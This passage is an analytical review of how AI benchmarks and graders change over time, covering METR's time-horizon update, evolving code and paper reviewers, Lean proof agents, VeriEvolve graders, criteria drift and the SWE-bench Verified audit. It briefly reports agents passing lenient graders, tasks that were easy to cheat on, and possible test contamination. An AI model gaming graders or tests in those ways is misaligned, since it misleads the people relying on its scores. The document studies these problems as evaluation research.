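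Difficulty carried over only moderately between languages. On the mathematics problems, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over at all, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Poor estimates don't seem to explain this, since parameter estimates from two halves of the pool of language models agreed well within a single language. Some problems had nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across much of the range.

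A translation changes more of an item than most test updates would, so rewording a few bug reports probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still, they are a reason to estimate an item's difficulty again after rewriting it, and to avoid linking tests in a way that depends on discriminations. To find items that had shifted, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable ranks as anchors and measured the others against them. This is sensible, but it uses the same responses to choose the anchors and to judge the other items.

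Rankings of whole agents were much more stable than the item parameters. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model to select half of the items, then ranked language models that had not been used to choose them. The ranking was almost the same as on the full benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.97 for mathematics and 1.00 for general questions. When they selected items using all the parameters of the three-parameter model, the correlation for general questions fell to 0.69.

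### METR's change of test

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, links its tests by how long people take to complete the tasks, instead of by anchors. It pays professionals to attempt each task and records the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

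As METR sets out in a note of March 2026, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\log h - \log t))}$$

where $h$ is the agent's time horizon. This is the two-parameter model again, with $\log h$ as ability and $\log t$ as difficulty, except that the slope $\beta$ belongs to the agent and not to the item. Because the difficulty comes from people and not from the agents' own results, METR can place a new task on the scale without any anchors.

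In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1, with a second, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 of the old tasks exactly as they were. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR then ran 14 of its 33 language models again. The models themselves hadn't changed, so this was a natural experiment in what a new test does to scores:

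| Language model | Horizon on Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which are wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). But comparisons between models changed substantially. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version on the old tasks, but the difference almost disappeared on the new ones.

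The estimated doubling time for horizons also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023. This raises the estimated growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval, which started at 129 days, but this is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems. METR points out that the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share many tasks.

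The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends start from the same three estimates, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the improvement in the task set "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". On the psychometric view this is a serious admission, because a common scale is supposed to measure the same quantity even when the tasks change. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) computes horizons on a collection of mathematical puzzles and treats them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of tasks and people.

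### The effect of the tasks and of the software

In the same release METR changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This software is part of the harness, so replacing it also changes the agent. Three models attempted both sets of tasks on both systems, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are their horizons in minutes:

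| Language model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in horizon, and that the software caused a fairly small share. The results for o3 on the new tasks fit this conclusion, since the software made a difference of only 3%. But on the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% and GPT-4o's by 35%, and both models scored significantly higher with Vivaria, the old software, when METR compared the results task by task. For GPT-4o, changing only the software lowered the horizon about as much as changing only the tasks. Neither change had much effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

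The 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is easier to interpret. METR ran this version on the new tasks with the old software, before the model was withdrawn, so the fall can only come from the tasks and from chance.

### Tasks that suit one model

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so their solutions could have leaked. When METR left these tasks out, most horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these problems and from 25% to 100% on another.

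A leaked anchor would produce this pattern. But Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did unusually well on other optimisation problems, so METR thinks the results are probably legitimate. A test for differential item functioning would flag these tasks whether the anchor had leaked or the improvement was real. If developers drop every flagged item, they also discard evidence of real but uneven improvement.

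Curve fitting can also lower a model's estimated ability when its results improve, which makes the scale hard to defend. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The easy failures had made the curve shallower, and without them a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If the slope is held fixed, extra successes can only raise the estimate. METR found that using a single slope for all models also best predicted results on unseen tasks.

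### Extending the scale to longer tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 also soon stopped giving reliable measurements for the most capable models. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so rapid progress made longer tasks necessary. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

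In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set. In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful.

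There are two obvious ways to join tasks like these to an older scale. One is to keep using the time humans need to complete them, but this gets harder as tasks get longer, because few people will spend days on a test. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five had measured times, and the rest were estimated. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Open-ended work is also harder to time, because the time needed to design a useful evaluation, for example, depends on how useful the evaluation has to be.

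The other way is to link the two sets of tasks by running the same agents on both. Agents that solve nearly all of the old tasks or almost none of the new ones contribute very little information, so the link depends on the agents in between. Errors also build up over a series of replacements. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 units of ability, nine links in a row have a combined error of 0.3.

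### Whether human time measures difficulty evenly

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes a human always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 language models. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, and allowed individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than expected for their length.

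Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new model predicted unseen results better than METR's formula on all 12 measures tried. Both versions of GPT-4 in METR's comparison fall in the flat region, where the estimated horizon depends heavily on how the curve is fitted.

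Nguyen and Fithian also found evidence for the psychometric view. When they rescaled the abilities their model estimated and plotted those instead of its time horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. METR's figures may therefore measure ability well even where they measure human time poorly. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same steady relationship should hold for longer tasks, and checks that assume a straight line won't reveal a new bend.

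Errors in the human times can change the horizons without changing how fast they grow. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every treatment of the uncertainty in human times, while accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times would then understate the difficulty of those tasks. The available data couldn't rule this out. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 changed the doubling time more than any treatment of the uncertainty in human times did, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the timing of people.

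A single number for ability also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's formula predicts about 60%. So two versions with equal horizons may succeed at quite different tasks, and one could be much less useful to someone who depends on a particular kind of task.

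### Whether ability comes in equal steps

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount of change, as it does in degrees Celsius. We need such a scale to say that one upgrade was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is speeding up. Lewis argues that item response models only appear to supply one.

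The reason is that the size of the steps comes from the shape of the curve that the researchers chose, and other shapes can fit the data about as well. METR's formula shows how little the data settle. It can be rewritten without any logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\log h - \log t))} = \frac{h^\beta}{h^\beta + t^\beta}$$

Both sides predict exactly the same results. It is natural to treat $\log h$ as the agent's ability on the left side and $h$ on the right. Four successive versions with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours improve at a steady rate if ability is $\log h$ and at an accelerating rate if it is $h$, and no test result could show which is correct.

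Lewis thinks the second reading leads to absurd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade added more ability than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

Psychologists face this difficulty in vertical scaling, where they link tests for children of different ages to track their growth over several years. Differences between children appear to widen or shrink with age depending on the method, and there is little evidence to show which result is right. Lewis suspects a similar effect in METR's data, where about a quarter of the tasks are very short single steps and most of the others take many steps. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a single-step task, but from 12% to 36% on a task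 that needs 20 successful steps in a row. Steady progress could then look like a sudden acceleration when agents moved on from the short tasks to the long ones, which might explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

Defenders of item response models can cite the one-parameter model. If all items have the same discrimination, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item, so ability is measured on an interval scale. Lewis accepts this but replies that the scale measures success at answering test questions, which need not have a linear relationship to skill at the work itself.

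This objection most weakens claims about rates of progress. To decide whether a new version is better than the old one, developers only need a scale that puts the two versions in the right order, and stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the order. If they also need to know how much better the new version is, they can avoid units of ability and report each version's chance of success on a stated pool of tasks, for example that the old version fixes 60% of the bugs their users report and the new one fixes 80%. They would then have to say which users and which bugs they mean, and use the same description whenever they replace the test.

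## The view that the standard may change under set conditions

A set of bug reports that represented users' needs well two years ago may represent them badly today. Developers can keep using it for comparison, but the comparison matters less each year. On this view, a task can stay the same when its standard of success changes, provided that someone with the authority to change the standard approves the change, justifies it by the true objective and records it. This is similar to a country amending its constitution by the procedure set out in the constitution. After such a change, the developers have to rescore old results, as in the example of the security scan, or stop using them.

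The best argument for this view is that a fixed standard can become a bad one even if it was good at the start. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a search for AI agents that write research papers, with a language model as the reviewer. When the reviewer stayed the same, it eventually accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer be used to tell which writer was better. It also matched human decisions on only about 78% of a labelled set of papers. In a search that could replace its reviewer, agreement with human decisions reached about 95%, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

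### One frozen grader at a time

The Red Queen Gödel Machine extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the graders change as well as the agents. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, graders, and an agent that edits the whole workspace. The system divides its search into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen grader judges all the agents that need one, so they all face the same standard.

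Meanwhile, the system also edits graders, and it tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For paper reviewing, the labels are real decisions to accept or reject. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the challengers with the current grader by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the anchor:

$$\text{score}(e) = \text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S_e,\ 1+F_e)$$

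Here $S_e$ and $F_e$ count the labelled examples that grader $e$ judged correctly and incorrectly. A grader that is right on 3 of 5 examples scores about 0.27. One that is right on 60 of 100 scores higher, about 0.52, because its result is much less likely to be luck. The highest-scoring grader is used for the next epoch, and the current grader wins any tie.

When the grader changes, the system erases every record that depended on the old grader. Suppose a version of the bug-fixing agent has passed 30 of 40 automated tests, and the old code reviewer has approved 36 of its 40 repairs. The system keeps the test results and erases the approvals. If the search returns to this version, the new reviewer judges the saved repairs again and might approve 24. Combining the two sets of verdicts would give 60 approvals out of 80, which describes neither reviewer's standard. When Iacob and colleagues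 switched erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a grader was replaced, and the system eventually stopped replacing graders.

Rescoring could take a lot of computation, so the system considers replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if it rescored every old record each time, it would rescore in total at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

### What the replacement rule guarantees

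Let $Q(e)$ be the score that grader $e$ would get on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true figure. Then the new grader satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ \max_{e} Q(e) - 2\eta \ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

In the worst case, the estimates understate the best grader's score by $\eta$ and overstate the winner's by $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.03$, a grader whose true score is 0.75 could displace one whose true score is 0.80, but a grader at 0.73 could not. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor and compares the exact scores, $\eta$ is zero and every replacement scores higher on the anchor than the grader it replaces.

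With few labelled examples, the bound guarantees almost nothing. If the grader that got 3 of 5 right has a true score of 0.6, its cautious estimate of 0.27 is 0.33 too low, and the bound allows a loss of 0.66. A grader's cautious estimate can also rise just because the system has tested it on more examples. The bound covers only the labelled examples, so a grader could improve on those and get worse at judging what the agents now produce.

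### The DeepSWE result

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Automated tests scored the coding agents, and an evolving code reviewer also judged their work. The best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a similar search without the reviewer. If the two results are independent, the standard error of this 7-point difference is about 11 points.

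The reviewers' verdicts also don't seem to explain the gain. The system changed reviewers 11 times, but only three of these changes came before it produced the winning coding agent. These are the results for four of the reviewers, in the order in which they served:

| Reviewer | Cautious score on the anchor | Accepted code that passed the tests | Accepted code that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
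| First replacement | 0.22 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| A later one | 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Second to last | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Last | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

Every reviewer before the last one accepted most of the code, whether or not it worked, and Iacob and colleagues concede that these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". A better explanation may be that the coder and the reviewer shared much of their code, so edits intended for one could help the other. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected code that both used.

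The last reviewer was better overall but much harsher. On code that both it and earlier reviewers had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing code, compared with their 85%, but only 47% of the working code, compared with their 89%. A replacement rule based only on the total score can therefore cause regressions in the grader, just as a similar gate can in an agent.

### Winners without an anchor

The automated tests made it possible to compare coding agents from different epochs. Research papers have no such test, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the best writer of one epoch can be compared only with other writers from that epoch. To compare writers across epochs, they had to go back to a fixed standard, a panel of four language-model reviewers. The panel accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the best writer from a search with a fixed reviewer.

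One of the panel's reviewers came from the same search as the evolved writer, but the gap is similar without that reviewer, at about 44% against 26%. The reviewers disagreed widely about the papers' quality, with acceptance rates for the best writer ranging from 5% to 86%. No human expert judged the papers, so the evidence that the evolved writer is better depends on which model reviewers one trusts.

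A similar check on mathematical proofs removed the evolved system's apparent advantage. The best evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of three graders, and a system designed by people averaged 4.07. One of the graders had evolved alongside the proof writer, and without that grader the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

The researchers also changed what counted as a good reviewer. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The evolving system therefore collected AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them:

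$$Q_P = \tfrac12\,p_+ + \tfrac14\,p_- + \tfrac14\,r_P$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the reviewer's accuracy on papers that people had accepted and rejected, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of papers of either kind, but its accuracy on human decisions was 80%, down from 84% for the previous reviewer. The researchers made this change openly and gave a reason for it. However, nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection, or whether the two kinds of paper deserved equal acceptance rates. The researchers had decided that equal treatment was worth some lost accuracy, a judgment they could not have based on the anchor alone.

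### Harder problems with the same proof checker

Other systems change the problems but keep the criterion fixed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, did this with agents that write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematical arguments. The agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and methods, but not the software that accepts or rejects their proofs. It rechecks every proof, rejects placeholders for missing steps, and blocks commands that could substitute a different theorem.

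The agents work on 76 problems at three levels, from short exercises to problems from a university competition. If the best agent of a generation solves more than 30% of the set, the system retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The replacements come from the same level, or from the next level if the best agent solves at least 70% of the current level.

To keep scores comparable, the system links the old and new sets by running the best agent on both. If $r_t$ is its score on the old set and $r_{t+1}$ its score on the new one, a difficulty coefficient changes as follows:

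$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

The system multiplies all scores on the new set by this coefficient. If the best agent solves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the coefficient rises by a factor of 1.25, and another agent that solves 40% of the new set gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Using a single agent as the link is unreliable because the best agent of a generation often owes part of its score to luck. Suppose its real success rate is 36% but it happened to score 40%. If it then scores 36% on a new set of equally hard problems, the coefficient still rises by 11%. The coefficient reached 3.17 by the fifteenth generation. Average inflation of 8% per generation would produce that figure on its own, though the problems did also get harder.

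The researchers therefore compared agents on 244 separate problems that never changed. The best agent from the search with changing problems solved 45.1% of them, and the best from a search with fixed problems solved 32.0%. However, the researchers ran each kind of search only once, and they tested nine agents from the first but only two from the second. A second-generation agent from the first search had already solved 38.9%, when its problem set had hardly changed. Much of the gap may be due to chance.

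Iacob and colleagues have slightly stronger evidence that changing the problems helps, which comes from the robot-reward task in the Hyperagents experiments. They ran five searches in which the robot practised walking with larger and larger obstacles, and five without obstacles. On a separate jumping test, the searches with obstacles averaged 0.365 and those without averaged 0.306. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without.

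Moving an agent from Lean exercises to competition problems changes its task, because the problems it faces are part of the task. What counts as a valid proof stays the same. Defenders of this view can accept this change because it follows a published rule and the agents can still be tested on a fixed set of problems to see whether they are improving.

### Graders that must keep their earlier verdicts

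Most practical work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, tried to have language models write graders for tasks such as reorganising files. One model reads the instructions and describes examples of correct and incorrect results. Another writes a program that tells the two apart. This grader then stays fixed while the system searches for better ways to do the task.

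The grader can be revised only between searches. A revision starts when the grader has accepted a result that an outside check rejects. The system compares this result with one from a stronger agent and builds new test cases from the differences that matter under the instructions. The revised grader must judge the new cases correctly, accept the stronger agent's result, reject every result that was wrongly accepted earlier, and give the same verdict as before on all the older test cases.

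In one task, a weaker agent had to copy a tree of folders and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty ones. The first grader checked only five of the eight, and the agent passed with three missing. The revised grader checked all eight, and the agent then produced a result that passed both this grader and the outside check. Across 30 file tasks, the agent's successes, as measured by the outside check, rose from 6 to 18 before any graders were revised. Revising the graders removed all three of the agent's false passes, but the agent solved only one of those three tasks afterwards.

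Keeping every old verdict prevents the kind of regression seen in the DeepSWE reviewer, but it also makes any mistaken label among the old test cases permanent. Only a wrongly accepted result starts a revision, so the procedure is better at finding leniency than unfair rejections. The original graders had also wrongly rejected six of the 122 different results that agents produced.

The benchmark's authors supplied the outside check, and the system still needed it to admit graders to the study and find the graders' errors. Li, Yuksel and colleagues looked at whether disagreement between a strong and a weak agent could replace that check. It would have flagged all three false passes, but also 10 of the 18 correct results.

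### People revise their criteria while grading

The trusted labels in an anchor usually come from people, who may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) gave nine developers a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." In the standard exercise, the model had to pick out names from 100 tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every item to be a proper noun, but after looking at more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

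The researchers call this criteria drift. A developer who adds a criterion after discovering a new kind of mistake has probably got closer to the true objective, but relaxing "every item" to "most items" may just adapt the standard to what the model can do. Holding people to their first criteria isn't a good solution either. One developer gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. It would be better to let people revise their criteria and then have them regrade everything they judged under the old ones, which is the human equivalent of the Red Queen system's erasure rule.

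Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) found similar changes in a later test, reported in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI advice after reading only the request, then revise them after seeing three answers. The groups' criteria became more alike because everyone started to refer to features of the answers, which could make people overlook what all the answers lack. The specialists wrote many of their most demanding criteria, such as limits on added sugar, before they had seen any answers. No group got more time to think without seeing answers, so the study can't show how much of the change came from seeing them.

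In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate several AI-generated research ideas and one idea written by people. The researchers rated the human idea again, alongside a new selection of AI ideas, typically about three weeks later. Individual ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The relative weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably.

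Between the two rounds, the researchers had tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings. The second selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the difference was −0.16 after they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. They conclude that the gain disappeared, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. One repeated idea per person is too little to correct precisely for changes in standards. The study is better evidence that people's ratings are inconsistent than that their standards moved in one direction.

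### Planned changes in US and EU law

Regulators have to decide when a modified product needs a new review. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

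Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the maker has to use such a plan to describe the intended changes, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker therefore sets the test methods and acceptance criteria before it builds the new version. The device must also keep its intended use. For example, a plan could let a company retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans, as long as each new version meets the agreed accuracy. The company could not use the plan to turn the software into a tool for choosing treatments.

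The law also has a safeguard against gradual drift. Makers can get many devices authorised by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that device has changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes, so a long series of small, approved changes can't move the starting point for the next company's device.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a similar distinction for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count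 as substantial.

The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable control. A company that calls its product a hiring assistant can change more without altering the purpose than one that calls it a tool for checking qualifications. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also does the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a change control plan before it takes effect. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

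Both laws come close to the view that a standard may change under set conditions. Neither requires the weights or code to stay the same, and both give special treatment to changes that somebody specified and assessed in advance. But a company can only assess changes it knows about, and a supplier's model update may change nothing in the product's own code, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*.

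### When the anchor ages

A rule for replacing a grader is only as good as the labels used to decide the replacement. Suppose a grader judges 90% of traditional repairs correctly but only 60% of repairs in a new style, and the anchor contains only traditional ones. As the new style grows from a fifth of the agent's repairs to four fifths, the grader's accuracy falls from 84% to 66%, while its score on the anchor stays at 90%. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this loss of agreement between an unchanged grader and what people intend.

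Better agents can cause the same problem. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) studied graders that compare every system with a single reference model, and found that these graders rank systems well only within certain ranges of ability. A reference model may therefore stop distinguishing between agents as they improve. Iacob and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which a weak or biased anchor lets graders drift over successive epochs, but a good one limits them to the distinctions already in its labels.

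Developers can add newly labelled examples, but that changes the anchor, and the rule for replacing graders doesn't cover when to accept a new anchor. Having another model check the labels doesn't solve this, because that model would need checking too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that chains of models grading one another can agree closely while moving away from human judgement, for example because a shared preference for fluent writing may grow at each step. At some point people have to judge new work themselves.

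### Who controls the labels

Whoever supplies the labels can change the task without breaking the procedural rules. For example, an anchor might contain 100 repairs, 20 of which are quick but insecure. If the labels mark those 20 as bad, a grader that rejects insecure code can score 100. If a manager who wants faster releases relabels them as good, the same grader scores 80, and a challenger that ignores security can score 100. The system then replaces the first grader with the second, erases the old verdicts, and records an improvement, and every later version of the agent will learn that security doesn't matter.

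Whoever writes a fixed test can abuse it in the same way, so the risk of abuse is hardly a reason to prefer one. Defenders of changeable standards can also say that relabelling the repairs changes the standard, so it needs its own reason and approval. This requirement protects the software's users only if the person who approves the new labels has no stake in a higher score, and if the users, or someone acting for them, can see the labels and object.

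## Does an unchanged test still set the same task for a changed agent?

Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent change only the agent and keep the same 100 bug reports and test suites. Anyone who trusts a fixed outside test will conclude that both versions attempted the same task. On the psychometric view, that depends on how each version passes the tests, because one may have to diagnose a bug whose fix the other remembers. People who hold these two views can therefore accept the same results but disagree about whether a rise from 60 to 80 passes is an improvement.

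### When the situations or the right answers change

Statisticians describe the data for a task with two variables. Here $x$ is a situation, such as a bug report with the relevant code, and $y$ is the correct answer. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Dataset shift is a difference in this distribution between the test and later use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes:

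- In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't. Users might start to send a larger share of hard bugs, each with the same correct repair as before, and an unchanged agent would then succeed less often.
- In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't. Suppose the agent first has to decide whether a report describes a real fault or a user's mistake. After a careless release, real faults might rise from 50% to 80% of reports, although reports of each kind read just as they did before.
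- In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. If the maintainers decide that a missing settings file should stop the program, where it used to load the defaults, the same report calls for a different repair.

Label shift and covariate shift can look identical to the developers. Suppose the words "stopped working" appear in 30% of reports of real faults and 60% of mistaken reports. When half of all reports are real, a report with these words has a one in three chance of being real. When 80% are real, the chance is two in three, so an agent that always closes such reports goes from usually right to usually wrong. The developers would see only that the share of reports containing the words had fallen from 45% to 36%. Covariate shift could cause the same fall, but then only about 53% of all reports would be real. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under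 its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish these two kinds of shift, so the developers would have to check some of the new reports by hand.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can cope with arbitrary changes in the right answers. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur when people define categories relative to some frame of reference. "Bug" is such a category, because whether a program's behaviour is a bug depends on what its maintainers intend.

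Freezing a test keeps its problems and accepted answers the same, which prevents all three shifts within the test. The test may become a worse guide to what users need as its problems go out of date, but both versions of the agent still face the same ones. Changing the agent raises a different difficulty, because neither factor describes how the agent gets from a problem to an answer. A new tool can also put the agent in situations that the old version never met, such as a page of search results. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains that the usual measures of change in $P(y \mid x)$ are ill-defined where old and new situations don't overlap.

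### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. To build it, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and kept 500. By 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limits or from flaws in the benchmark.

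OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs because of details in how the agent had written them. One suite required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults and the tests covered all of them, but the description covered only one. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

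The 59.4% figure comes from OpenAI's audit of problems that o3 had trouble with, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests let wrong repairs pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for such tests by generating plausible but wrong repairs and adding tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five repairs that the originals had accepted. About three quarters of the bad repairs used the wrong logic or fixed only part of the problem. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all of the top 30 submissions changed rank under the stronger tests.

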